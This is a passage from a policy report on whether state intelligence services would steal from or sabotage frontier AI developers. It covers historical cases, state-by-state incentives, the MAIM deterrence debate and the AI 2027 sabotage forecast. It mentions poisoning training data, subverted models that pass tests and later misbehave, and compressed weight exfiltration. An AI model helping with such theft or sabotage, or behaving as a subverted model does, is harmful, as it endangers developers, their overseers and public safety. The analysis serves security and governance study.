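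The Conversation's *New cyber attack model helps hackers time the next Stuxnet* applies the model to Stuxnet. The stakes were very high for the United States, and the malware had high stealth, staying hidden for nearly 17 months, but low persistence. Under the model, the best course was to use it as soon as it was ready, which the article says the United States and Israel did. This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because Axelrod and Iliev illustrated the model with four cases whose outcomes they already knew, and stealth is much easier to estimate after an operation than before it.

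A service could also steal first and sabotage later with the same agent. Assume that the four months of access in the early case cover only the agent's future reports, not any later sabotage. Stealing early scores 1.5, and the agent has a 70% chance of surviving to carry out the late sabotage, which scores 2.8. The plan is then worth 1.5 + 0.7 × 2.8, or about 3.5, while keeping the agent quiet until the late stage is worth 2.8 at most. Stealing first is better unless the later sabotage would score more than 5, because the 30% risk of losing the agent would then outweigh the gain from the theft.

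The early theft might also help with the sabotage, because documents about the training systems would show the service what it could damage and how soon anyone would notice. But someone who can read those documents can't necessarily change the systems they describe. The plan also fails if the developer discovers the theft late and tightens its controls without identifying the thief.

### Do states that are behind steal, and states that are ahead sabotage?

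The gap calculation suggests that a state that is behind should steal, because it would gain from a copy, while a state that is ahead has nothing to copy and should sabotage if it acts at all. There is little evidence, but the best-known cases from other technologies are a reasonable test of this rule.

| Case | Position of the attacker | What it did | Does the rule fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project | Behind | Stole | Yes |
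| Raids on Norwegian heavy water | Ahead, but afraid of being behind | Sabotaged | Only in hindsight |
| Operation Merlin | Far ahead | Sabotaged | Yes |
| Stuxnet | Far ahead | Sabotaged | Yes |
| Chinese espionage on the F-35 | Behind | Stole | Yes |
| Volt Typhoon | Behind in many of the same technologies | Prepared sabotage | No |

The Soviet case fits best. Soviet intelligence had several sources inside the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The most important was Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who passed on the design of the plutonium bomb. The Soviet Union tested a near copy in August 1949, and historians usually estimate that espionage saved it one or two years. It still had to find uranium and build reactors, much as someone with stolen weights still has to find chips. Sabotage would have made little sense, since it would have endangered these sources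 to slow a wartime ally whose work Moscow was copying. Fuchs confessed in January 1950, after the test, when Moscow already had most of what it had recruited him to provide.

The raids on Norwegian heavy water are harder to classify. German physicists wanted heavy water for a nuclear reactor, and their main source was a plant at Vemork in occupied Norway. A British raid by glider failed disastrously in November 1942. Norwegian commandos blew up the production equipment the following February, but the plant was running again within months. American bombers then attacked it, and in February 1944 saboteurs sank a ferry carrying much of the remaining stock to Germany.

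The Allies were well ahead of Germany, as the rule requires, but they didn't know it. They attacked largely because they feared that Germany might build a bomb first. A service acts on its estimate of the gap, which may be badly wrong. Because Britain and Germany were already at war, there was little further retaliation to fear, although Norwegian civilians died on the ferry. The case also involved stealing in order to sabotage, because the plant's former chief engineer, Jomar Brun, had escaped to Britain with its drawings and helped plan the commando raid.

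Operation Merlin, like Stuxnet, targeted Iran's nuclear programme. According to Banerjee, the CIA fed Iran flawed designs for a nuclear weapon. The United States had nothing to learn from Iran about building bombs, so theft would have revealed only Iran's progress. Merlin also needed no agent inside the Iranian programme, so the CIA had little access to lose. But the journalist James Risen later reported that the Russian go-between had noticed the flaws and alerted the Iranians to them. If so, the designs may have helped Iran. An AI developer could similarly leave plausible but faulty methods where thieves would look, which gives thieves another reason to doubt what they have stolen.

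The two operations fit the rule, but they are weak evidence for it. The United States wanted Iran never to have the weapon, rather than to stay a few months ahead in a race, and copying was useless for that purpose however large or small the gap between the two countries was.

China's record contradicts the rule most clearly, because China both steals and sabotages. In 2016 a Chinese businessman, Su Bin, pleaded guilty in an American court to conspiring with hackers in China to steal data on US military aircraft, including the F-35 fighter. China was behind in stealth aircraft and had the factories to use what it learned, though nobody outside China knows how much time the theft saved. Rovner says that using stolen information to catch up in conventional arms has had mixed results.

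Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a group of Chinese state hackers. According to American agencies, the group has hidden in networks that run US communications, energy, transport and water so that it could disrupt them in a crisis. *Cyber Red Flags*, published by interface, places the campaign between political espionage and armed conflict, and notes that states may be unwilling or legally unable to answer such operations with coercion. China values this access for the damage it could do later, not for anything it could copy, so it has been content to wait. Waiting is also roughly the best choice under the timing model.

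Weaker states sabotage too. Rovner mentions alleged Iranian efforts to disable thousands of computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco, and North Korea attacked Sony in revenge for a film. Leading states also steal, as Hayden's remark about personnel records suggests. A better rule would be that a state steals something if it can use it and otherwise sabotages it. Almost every state could use frontier AI, which favours theft, but a state without the chips to run a stolen model would choose sabotage under this rule.

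Secrecy makes all of this less certain. Banerjee knows of few cases in which states have successfully sabotaged one another's technology programmes, and suspects that nobody hears about the most successful ones. The known cases mostly became public by accident or because secrecy was no longer needed. Stuxnet spread too far, American codebreakers read Soviet cables, and the Allies were proud of the heavy water raids once they had won the war.

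This also affects Maschmeyer's pessimism about sabotage. If discovery usually means failure, the operations that scholars can study will include too many failures and omit any sabotage that passed for an ordinary fault. The record of theft is skewed too, but less so, because a copied weapon eventually appears on a runway or at a test site and people wonder where it came from. The known cases are therefore better evidence that states do both than of how often they do either.

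### How the calculation differs between states

How an intelligence service would weigh theft against sabotage depends on which state it serves. No government has published how it would choose between stealing from an AI developer and sabotaging one, so the conclusions below about each state are inferences from its position and past behaviour.

China probably has the strongest case for theft. Rovner wrote in 2019 that China's main effort in foreign cyberspace was stealing intellectual property. Its AI companies are close enough behind the American leaders to use what they stole, although a shortage of chips would reduce the benefit. China would gain less from sabotage because the United States has several leading developers. If the second-place developer is one month behind the leader, delaying the leader by three months narrows the national gap by only one month. To gain all three months,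 China would have to sabotage several companies at once, and each additional operation would add to the risk of exposure.

The Cipher Brief's opinion piece nevertheless predicts that China will consider both theft and sabotage. Its example of sabotage is a model that passes its tests and later misbehaves in American defence systems or critical infrastructure, which this report calls subversion. That would fit the pattern of Volt Typhoon. China's most likely policy is to steal now and keep a means of disruption in reserve. This is an inference from other industries, and there is no public evidence that China has placed such a means inside an AI developer.

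The United States has little reason to steal Chinese weights, because its own models are better and anyone can download many of the best Chinese ones. It has a strong reason to watch China's progress, because a leader needs to know how close its rival is. An agent who can report that is worth more to Washington than a copy of a weaker model, so A is high and the V of theft is close to zero. Sabotage is the option that would extend the American lead, and Stuxnet and Merlin show that American governments have been willing to use it against a programme they feared. In 2018 the Trump administration replaced the rules for approving cyberattacks with a process that officials described as much quicker, according to Vavra, a reporter for CyberScoop.

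However, the United States has the most to lose if sabotaging AI developers becomes normal, because it has more developers worth sabotaging than any other country. An American service would probably prefer collecting intelligence to sabotage as long as it believed its country was safely ahead in AI.

Russia is in a different position because it has no developer near the frontier and few advanced chips. A stolen model might help its hackers and propagandists, but it wouldn't make Russia a competitor at the frontier. Sabotaging an American developer wouldn't either, and would mainly benefit China. Russia has long experience of disruption, but when Maschmeyer tested his theory on five major Russian operations against Ukraine, he found that they delivered limited strategic value. RUSI's *On the Promises and Consequences of the Intelligence Contest in Cyberspace* also concludes that cyber operations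 have not been decisive in that conflict.

Russia probably differs most from other countries in R. Western countries have already imposed heavy sanctions on it, so the threat of more may deter it less than it would deter China. That makes sabotage less risky for Russia than for China, but not much more useful. Moscow might still want to hurt the American economy or embarrass a company that works with the US military, and months of lead don't measure how well sabotage serves those aims. Russia's intelligence services also spy patiently when that suits them. In the SolarWinds intrusion, Russian hackers entered US government agencies through a software supplier. An article in War on the Rocks treats that intrusion as espionage and distinguishes it from Russia's election meddling.

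North Korea's services need money, which changes nearly every term in the comparison between theft and sabotage. In February 2025, North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, according to the FBI. American prosecutors have also charged North Koreans with taking remote jobs at American companies under false identities. Most of these workers seem to want the salary, but some have copied their employers' data and demanded payment for it. Such a worker at an AI developer would be an insider from the first day, and losing that access would also mean losing the wages.

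North Korea's choice between theft and sabotage would probably depend less on the AI race than any other state's, and more on which threat a company would pay to avoid. It couldn't do much with a frontier model beyond running it for its hackers, and it gains nothing from delaying one American company relative to another. But it could use either theft or sabotage for extortion, and it may earn more by making a threat than by carrying it out. It might copy the weights and demand money for not publishing them, or threaten to damage a training run. It also fears retaliation less than most states do because it has so little trade left to lose.

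## When fear of a rival's lead makes sabotage attractive

The comparison in months of lead treats falling another month behind as a moderate loss. A government may see it differently if it expects a rival to build AI so powerful that nobody could catch up or resist afterwards. It could then decide that delaying the rival by almost any amount is worth losing an agent or suffering sanctions.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang built a national strategy around this fear in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They predict that states will sabotage any rival that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction,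 in which nuclear powers don't attack each other because the victim would destroy the attacker in return.

They also recommend that governments accept this standoff and make it more stable. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, complain that the paper doesn't clearly separate the prediction from the recommendation. The prediction matters more to an attacker's choice between theft and sabotage, and it could be right even if the recommendation is bad.

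### The premises of MAIM

The argument starts from the claim that a monopoly on superintelligence would let a state dominate its rivals. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of the earlier paper, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists might quickly develop new weapons and even undermine nuclear deterrence. They think the most plausible route to such a monopoly is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without humans. A lead of a few months could then grow very fast. A recursion could also produce an AI that its developer can't control, which would threaten every country, including the developer's allies.

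The argument also holds only if rival governments understand the danger and refuse to accept it. Hendrycks and Khoja say that an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia, and they assume that Chinese analysts are as aware of the stakes as American ones.

These governments must then be able to act. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier training needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that developers can't easily put them underground. Security at most developers is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

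The final premise is that the leading state will hold back because it would rather progress more slowly than risk a war. Without that restraint, there would be sabotage but no stable standoff.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, condenses the argument into three claims about China and the United States and gives odds for each. He puts the chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence at 70%. If so, he thinks there is a 60% chance that China will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack, and then a 60% chance that the United States will back down. The chance that all three hold is about 25%:

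0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

Multiplying the first two figures gives a 42% chance that China sets American AI back by six months or more, whether or not the United States gives way. The figures are one person's guesses, and multiplying them assumes that the claims are largely independent, though Delaney concedes that they affect one another. China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to hit back, and the United States might not race at all if it expected an attack, in which case the threat would have worked without any sabotage.

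### From espionage to open attack

A government needs to know how close its rival is before it can decide whether to act, so MAIM starts with spying. If the rival is too close, the government turns to covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run, and then to open cyberattacks. The next steps are physical attacks on data centres and their power supply, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Delaney's version also includes assassinating leading researchers and, as the most extreme step, nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere that would wreck electronics across the United States.

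*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's technical governance team, gives two reasons for escalating step by step. This gives the rival a chance to back down, and the attacker may not know whether a mild step is enough until it has tried one.

Spying remains useful throughout, because it can show an attacker what to damage and whether the damage worked. A frightened sponsor with an engineer inside a developer would therefore want the engineer to send reports before stealing weights or sabotaging research. The sponsor would most want to know whether the developer's AI can already do research without people.

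Spying on a rival can itself increase the fear. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, says there is little difference between monitoring a rival's progress and stealing its secrets to reach superintelligence first.

### Seeing the danger in time

Arnold, a political scientist, doubts that governments can judge how close a rival is. They can track chips, computing power and data centres, but better algorithms or more efficient ways of learning from data may matter just as much, and satellites can't detect those. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. Progress may also come in bursts too fast for a government to interpret, and from any of a dozen or more American developers. Arnold thinks China can monitor American progress more easily than the US can monitor China's, because American developers are less secure and Chinese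 ones are harder to infiltrate. Either country might also spread false information that understates its progress, to avoid provoking sabotage.

A government can therefore miss a breakthrough or react to one that hasn't happened. In Arnold's example of a false alarm, China stockpiles advanced chips for a nationwide cloud computing service, and the United States mistakes this for a surge towards superintelligence and activates its sabotage plans.

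Fear makes false alarms more likely, because it lowers the standard of evidence. Let p be the chance that the rival is about to gain an unbeatable lead, s the chance that sabotage would prevent it, L the loss if the rival succeeds, and C the expected cost of the attack, including retaliation. Sabotage is then worthwhile if

p × s × L > C

Suppose L is 20, C is 10 and s is one half. Even a government certain of the danger (p = 1) would only break even. If the government fears for its survival and puts L at 100, sabotage becomes worthwhile once p passes 20%. A government acting at that point would attack a harmless project about four times out of five. The numbers are invented, but they show how a government that fears for its survival can find sabotage worthwhile on intelligence that would be too weak to act on in an ordinary rivalry.

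Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr raised a similar worry in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, their review of MAIM for RAND. They warned that both sides would watch each other with near paranoia, which could lead to "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror" (quoted in Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*).

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They add that in most projections a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, giving rivals time to respond. They also want governments to agree on inspections and other verification so that states depend less on spies.

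This is a good defence of the prediction, since frightened governments may well sabotage one another on poor evidence whether or not anyone has named the practice, but it is a weaker defence of the recommendation. MIRI had already noticed that the plan for inspections is circular. A government is supposed to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage if a rival crosses a line, but it can't make that threat convincing without inspections to monitor the line. Espionage might provide that monitoring for now, if developers' security is as lax as Hendrycks and Khoja say, but it would become less reliable as security improved.

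### Where the red line lies

Hendrycks and Khoja propose that the red line, the threshold that would provoke sabotage, should be a recursion, such as a huge fleet of AIs designing the next generation of AI without human help. MIRI objects that this is about as late as a rival could react. A developer can also move gradually towards a recursion while doing ordinary product work, because a model that programs better will usually be better at AI research too. And developers cannot fully foresee how much ability later training will add.

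If the United States advances in small enough steps, no single step seems to justify an attack. Wildeford and Delaney call this the "salami slicing problem".

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can work without an exact threshold. American generals have indicated that they would respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force. They haven't defined "sufficiently destructive", yet nobody has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack. If talks fail, Hendrycks and Khoja say, a state can use mild sabotage to signal to a rival that it has gone too far.

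The comparison with the power grid supports the argument less than it seems to. Everyone can recognise a nationwide blackout, even if nobody had agreed beforehand how bad it would have to be. But if AI systems went from doing half of a developer's research to two-thirds, outsiders might not notice, and a government that responded with sabotage would struggle to explain what it was objecting to.

This difficulty affects deterrence much more than it affects sabotage. To deter a rival, a government has to make clear what it won't tolerate, but it can use sabotage to slow the rival down at any time without explaining why. If red lines are vague, the sabotage that MAIM predicts could therefore happen without the restraint that MAIM is supposed to produce.

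MIRI would prefer to draw the line much earlier, for example at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Other countries could monitor both more easily. An earlier line would delay some of AI's benefits as well as its dangers.

### Whether a delay is enough

MIRI expects sabotage to slow AI development but not stop it, partly because developers can go back to a checkpoint. Even Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached, and AI hardware may be harder to attack as a whole because different organisations run different machines in different places. A defender could also switch off the power before an attack had spread. The MIRI essay's author has played strategy games about the race to superintelligence, including one based on *AI 2027*. Players often covertly sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed the projects but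 did not stop them. The author had yet to see even missile strikes halt a project, but acknowledges that the sample is limited.

A government that fears a rival's lead may still value a delay highly. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in 2025. A six-month delay to every leading American developer would have closed that gap if Chinese developers had kept advancing. It would also have given the two governments time to negotiate.

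The RAND review makes a different objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. The threat of sabotage gives a state little reason to stop its project, because it loses the project whether it stops or is sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM is useful even against a state that won't stop. If its rivals tie their threats to the riskiest methods, the state has a reason to choose safer ones. Protecting its project against sabotage will also use up resources it could have spent on research.

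Another problem with the objection is that stopping need not be all or nothing. A state that gives up only fully automated research keeps its data centres and its other models, so it loses much less than a state whose data centres are destroyed. But this answer works only if rivals can tell automated research from ordinary development, which is the red line problem again.

### Retaliation and protection

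Wildeford and Delaney doubt that China could credibly threaten to sabotage American AI, because it would have to fear the American response. The first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy review said the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Mazarr adds that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

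Hendrycks and Khoja answer the complaint that nobody may know who carried out an attack by arguing that sabotage can deter even if the victim never identifies the saboteur. Anonymous sabotage can still delay a project, but it is harder to use as a warning. If the developer mistakes the damage for a bug, its government learns nothing about what the attacker will tolerate, but if the government recognises the damage as a foreign warning, it may retaliate. The mildest and most deniable sabotage is therefore the least useful for deterrence, which is MAIM's purpose, although it suits a government that only wants more time.

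Hidden attacks could also lead to war by mistake. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that a country might enter a confrontation without knowing that an enemy had already compromised its systems. Both sides might then go to war expecting to win.

These writers disagree about whether better protection would help. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening their AI projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, MAIM would depend on the threat of missiles alone, which would be dangerously unstable. Mazarr, by contrast, wants the United States to disperse, conceal and defend its AI facilities, and both countries to promise not to attack each other's progress. Frelinger and Mueller (2026),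 in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience.

Whether protecting a training system prevents an attack or provokes a physical one depends on how frightened the attacker is. Protection should discourage a government that sees sabotage as a convenient way to gain a few months. If a government believes its survival is at stake, it may instead consider attacking the building that houses the system.

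### Theft as an alternative

Fear of a rival's lead can also make theft more attractive. In a comment under Wildeford and Delaney's article, a reader who appears to have worked on *Superintelligence Strategy* wrote that stealing weights is arguably a kind of maiming, because it reduces the gap between states. "Maiming" is a loose term for theft, since the victim's project continues undamaged, but theft and sabotage can serve the same purpose. Delaney lists China's confidence that it can keep up, partly through theft, as a reason it might never attack.

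Hendrycks and Khoja think a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it could no longer hope to disrupt its rivals' projects or steal their best models. The possibility of theft may therefore make the world slightly safer in one respect, because a government that can steal a model has less reason to destroy the project that made it. Delaney suggests that people who want MAIM to work should not push for the highest level of security, since weaker security lets countries see one another's progress and makes cyberattacks an effective alternative to missiles.

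Theft is a poor substitute for sabotage if the government lacks the chips to use what it steals, a problem Delaney raises for China. A copy of the rival's model may reassure a government that fears domination. But if the government fears that the rival will lose control of its AI, a copy doesn't remove the danger and might create another AI that nobody can control. That fear makes sabotage or an agreement to slow down more attractive, however many chips the government has.

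### Whether the conditions hold in late 2026

In their 2026 report, Banerjee and Aarne judged that states were unlikely to invest heavily in sabotaging the AI models of the time, because the United States and China were not in an urgent race to build artificial general intelligence and AI was not yet instrumental in developing weapons. They thought AI could plausibly become central to weapons in the near future. If it did, they expected states to sabotage it, as they have sabotaged other military technology. They also noted that even the best-equipped states have a limited supply of undisclosed software flaws to exploit, and may not want to waste them on a minor target.

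American rhetoric fits their first condition more clearly than Chinese behaviour does. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence first, and Donald Trump has since declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues quote both, but wrote in October 2026 that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". According to most reports on official Chinese thinking, Mazarr says, Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model.

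The United States talks most about a race, but it is ahead, so it has less to fear from a rival's lead. China has more reason to fear the American lead, but apparently doesn't expect it to become decisive soon. That expectation could change quickly if an American developer announced a striking advance.

The evidence on using AI to design weapons is suggestive but old. Banerjee and Aarne report that the potential value of the US Defense Department's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion between August 2022 and August 2023. The contracts cover intelligence analysis, logistics, cybersecurity and strategic planning. These uses make AI valuable to the armed forces, and so a more attractive target, but they are not weapons design.

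Automated research is advancing too. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of AI improving itself have arguably begun, because coding agents now play a crucial part in AI engineering. This is not yet the recursion that Hendrycks and Khoja would treat as a red line, since their definition excludes research in which AI only assists people. But such gradual progress makes it hard to tell where the line is.

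In September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a dialogue with China on advanced AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The two governments could use the talks to explain what they would find intolerable, as Hendrycks and Khoja recommend, and the channel to ask about a suspicious failure before retaliating. Neither arrangement lets either government check what the other's developers are doing.

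Banerjee and Aarne's conditions are only partly met, but sabotage is probably more plausible now than when they wrote. A cautious intelligence service in this position would spy on its rival's progress and look for access it could later use for sabotage.

### Attacks on AI infrastructure so far

No government is publicly known to have sabotaged a rival's frontier training project in 2025 or 2026 to slow it down. In April 2025, MIRI asked why, apart from chip export limits, there were still no visible threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress. Perhaps no government thinks the danger is close enough, or theft still offers more for less risk. Sabotage may also have happened already, and the developer mistook it for a bug.

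Wartime damage to data centres is poor evidence for MAIM. An army may attack a data centre, as it would a power station or a telephone exchange, because banks, government offices and military units depend on it. The building may hold no chips for training frontier models, and the attacker may have no interest in who leads in AI. An attack would support MAIM's prediction if the attacker had targeted the sites where a rival trains its best models and had meant to delay that training.

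War could still make that kind of attack more likely. Delaney points out that if the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan, attacking AI infrastructure on American soil would seem less outlandish. China would have less additional retaliation to fear, and outsiders might be unable to tell whether it wanted to slow American AI research or just to win the war.

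## How attackers' priorities are likely to shift

Dean's April 2025 supplement to *AI 2027* is the fullest published forecast of how attackers might shift from theft to sabotage. It follows the branch of the scenario in which the United States and China race each other. OpenBrain, a fictional American developer, leads DeepCent, a fictional Chinese one, by about six months. In 2026 sabotage amounts to a few minor attempts to poison training data. China steals the weights of OpenBrain's most advanced model in early 2027, and both countries then attack each other's projects more and more aggressively.

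The saboteurs are covert at first, because a hidden bug can hold a project back for weeks or months. Later they care less about being discovered, because relations between the two countries are already so bad. Dean tentatively expects defenders to be gaining an advantage by 2028, as their own AI systems keep finding and repairing weaknesses.

### How much sabotage slows each side

The table gives Dean's estimates of how much sabotage slows each developer. It also shows how many times faster AI makes each developer's research.

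| Date | OpenBrain's research speed | DeepCent's research speed | US slows China by | China slows US by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 2 | 1.5 | 2% | 1% |
| April 2027 | 5 | 4 | 3% | 2% |
| August 2027 | 25 | 10 | 10% | 3% |
| December 2027 | 1,000 | 200 | 40% | 5% |

Each percentage is how much sabotage reduces a developer's research speed. DeepCent's speed of 200 in December 2027 already includes the 40% cut, so without sabotage it would have been about 333. The delay grows the longer the cut lasts. If a 40% cut lasted 30 days, DeepCent would lose 12 days of work at its normal pace.

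Dean's one worked example doesn't match his table. In the example, China holds OpenBrain's speed in August 2027 to 25 instead of 27.78, a cut of 10%. The table gives a cut of 3%, which would imply a speed of about 25.8 without interference. The mistake makes little difference to the scenario, but it is a reminder that his numbers are rough guesses.

The forecast does not show China moving from theft to effective sabotage, since Chinese sabotage never slows OpenBrain by more than 5%. Nearly all the growth in successful sabotage is American, and it comes from the American AI's greater skill at hacking. Dean measures this skill by the length of task an AI can complete half the time, counted in the hours a team of five experts would need. He forecasts that by December 2027 OpenBrain's AI will reach 200,000 hours and DeepCent's 4,000. DeepCent loses 40% of its speed even though China, which has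 feared American sabotage since mid-2026, has moved its researchers to an isolated site.

Dean bases the slowdowns mainly on hacking ability, so they are a poor guide to what a human agent could do. An engineer with permission to change OpenBrain's training code might do more damage than a Chinese AI trying to break in from outside.

### What the polls can support

Dean drew on two polls of people at AI security workshops. Twenty-seven of 30 participants answered the first, held in Berkeley in November 2024. Twenty-one agreed that a state would most likely steal a US company's frontier weights before 2030, four were neutral and two disagreed. Seventeen thought that no company would protect its weights to SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels, without strong legal pressure or incentives and government help. Fifteen doubted that the US government could bring a whole developer up to that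 level within six months, even with a budget of more than $100 billion.

The second poll, in January 2025, had only ten participants and a response rate of 90%, so perhaps nine people answered. On average they gave a 51% chance that 200 top researchers on an American government project would include at least one foreign spy or coerced person, even if the government had chosen them to avoid this. They gave 32% for a Chinese project. They also estimated that an American AI would need to be about 23 times better than China's at hacking, on Dean's measure, for sabotage to add a month to the American lead within three months. Dean treats that as a slowdown of roughly a third, and it is much of the support for his 40%.

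These are small samples of opinion. People who attend workshops on AI security may worry about theft more than other experts do, and nobody knows how good they are at forecasting it. The published questions also didn't ask them to compare theft with sabotage. The larger poll therefore supports the claim that specialists expect theft, but it doesn't show that they expect theft to be more common or more damaging than sabotage.

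Dean also estimates how many employees with access to the newest secrets are passing them to the other country, as spies or under coercion.

| Date | OpenBrain: staff with access | Of whom leaking | DeepCent: staff with access | Of whom leaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 1,000 | 5 | 200 | 0 |
| December 2025 | 1,500 | 10 | 1,000 | 10 |
| December 2026 | 2,000 | 20 | 400 | 3 |
| April 2027 | 300 | 3 | 300 | 1 |
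| August 2027 | 200 | 1 | 200 | 0 |
| December 2027 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

He starts from a rate of 0.5% for the American developer, roughly what he takes to have been the share of spies among the 1,000 most important people on the Manhattan Project. A simple formula connects this table to the poll. If each of n people independently has the same chance r of working for the other side, then

chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

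The poll's 51% chance that at least one of 200 people is compromised implies a rate of about 0.36% per person. At that rate, a developer with 2,000 such employees would have about seven who were compromised, and a developer that had cut the number to 100 would still have a 30% chance of having at least one. Dean's zero for December 2027 is therefore rather optimistic. Screening should remove the least trustworthy people first, but a foreign intelligence service would also focus its efforts on the few who remained.

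The estimates cover only people who leak. Someone who leaks documents because of threats against their family might refuse to sabotage a training run, or might not have permission to change one.

### One theft or several

In *AI 2027*, China steals only one model, although OpenBrain builds better ones during 2027. One of the scenario's authors said in an online discussion after publication that whether to include another theft had been a toss-up, and gave two main reasons for leaving it out. OpenBrain and the US government could quickly and cheaply make another theft harder and much slower, and China had less to gain because it was by then only two to three months behind. If copying the model and setting it up took two months, the earlier gap calculation implies that a second theft would gain China at most a month.

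A commenter on a draft of the scenario thought China would probably have stolen weights again. The commenter expected limits on outgoing data to protect the weights less well than the scenario assumes, because models were getting smaller and attackers might compress them further. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) found that compression could greatly shorten the time needed to copy a model out, though its tests were mainly on small models.

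Compression addresses the argument about cost but not the one about the small gap. That second argument is weaker than it looks, because a month's gap represents more progress once AI has sped up research. In August 2027, OpenBrain's research is 25 times faster than it would be without AI, and DeepCent's is 10 times faster. DeepCent would need two and a half months to match one month of OpenBrain's progress, so stealing even one month of that progress might still be worth the trouble.

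The scenario assumes that after OpenBrain restricts its connections, a second copy of the weights would take more than three months to steal, by which time it would be out of date. Repeated theft is therefore plausible if compression keeps copying quick, but otherwise hardly worthwhile. The disagreement is largely about how quickly weights can be copied, which nobody outside the developers can settle.

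The scenario's author also said the team had assumed, without much confidence, that sabotage by the two sides would roughly cancel out. In Dean's figures for the end of 2027, sabotage instead widens the gap between them. OpenBrain's research is five times as fast as DeepCent's, but would be only about three times as fast without sabotage. The author added that if attackers had a larger advantage over defenders, both projects might slow down a lot, as they would under MAIM.

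### A narrower gap and better substitutes

As a rival catches up with the leader, it gains less from stealing the leader's model weights and more from delaying the leader's research. If a country is eight months behind, delaying the leader by a month still leaves it seven months behind, but if it is one month behind, the same delay lets it draw level. A narrower gap therefore gives a rival more reason to choose sabotage over theft, though this effect is much weaker if several developers are close to the front, because the rival would have to delay them all.

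The narrowing gap between American and Chinese developers has less effect on a thief that wants a weapon. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) summarises a July 2025 meeting of about fifty experts. Many of them argued that stolen weights could still add to the dangerous abilities of a rival that seemed close behind, particularly if it adapted the model. They also worried about groups that can't train a frontier model at all. Chinese progress doesn't bring such a group any closer to building its own, although it may give the group a better model to download.

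Unreleased models also keep theft attractive. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had developed a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, the strongest it had announced until then. A rival that looked only at released models would underestimate how far behind it was, and so how much it could gain from theft. In a letter the same month, Senator Jim Banks asked how difficult it would be for China to steal the most powerful undisclosed models (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026).

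Distillation, however, reduces the incentive to steal weights, because a rival that can learn from a model's answers has less need of them. In a joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee (November 2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. The committee wanted Washington to support American alternatives to Chinese open-weight models, so it had some reason to play down what Chinese developers had achieved on their own. If the committee is right, China is already getting much of what it would want from a released model without stealing the weights.

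But a customer gets the model with its safeguards attached. According to rud.is' commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have the same weights. Fable has broader filters against dangerous requests, while Anthropic offers Mythos only by invitation. A customer who distils Fable learns from the answers that get through the filters, but a thief who copied its weights would have Mythos. As developers rely more on filters outside the model, stealing weights becomes more valuable compared with distillation, at least to someone who wants the blocked abilities.

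Distillation may also make sabotage somewhat more likely, even though it doesn't make sabotage more valuable. If a sponsor can copy most of a released model's ability through customer accounts, it can save its agent for things no customer can get, such as a new training method or the access needed to disrupt a later training run.

### Fewer people to recruit

Automation reduces the number of people a foreign intelligence service can approach. In Dean's forecast, the number of OpenBrain staff with access to the newest secrets falls from 2,000 to 100 within a year, because AI does more of the research and the developer keeps people's work separate. This would make all insider operations harder, probably theft of methods most of all, since a service that wants to hear about new ideas would have far fewer people to choose from.

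Someone who keeps their access may also be able to do more with it. An engineer who supervises thousands of AI researchers can misdirect far more work than one who writes code alone. The sponsor could then sabotage more through its agent, but would also lose more if the developer caught the agent, because a replacement would be hard to find.

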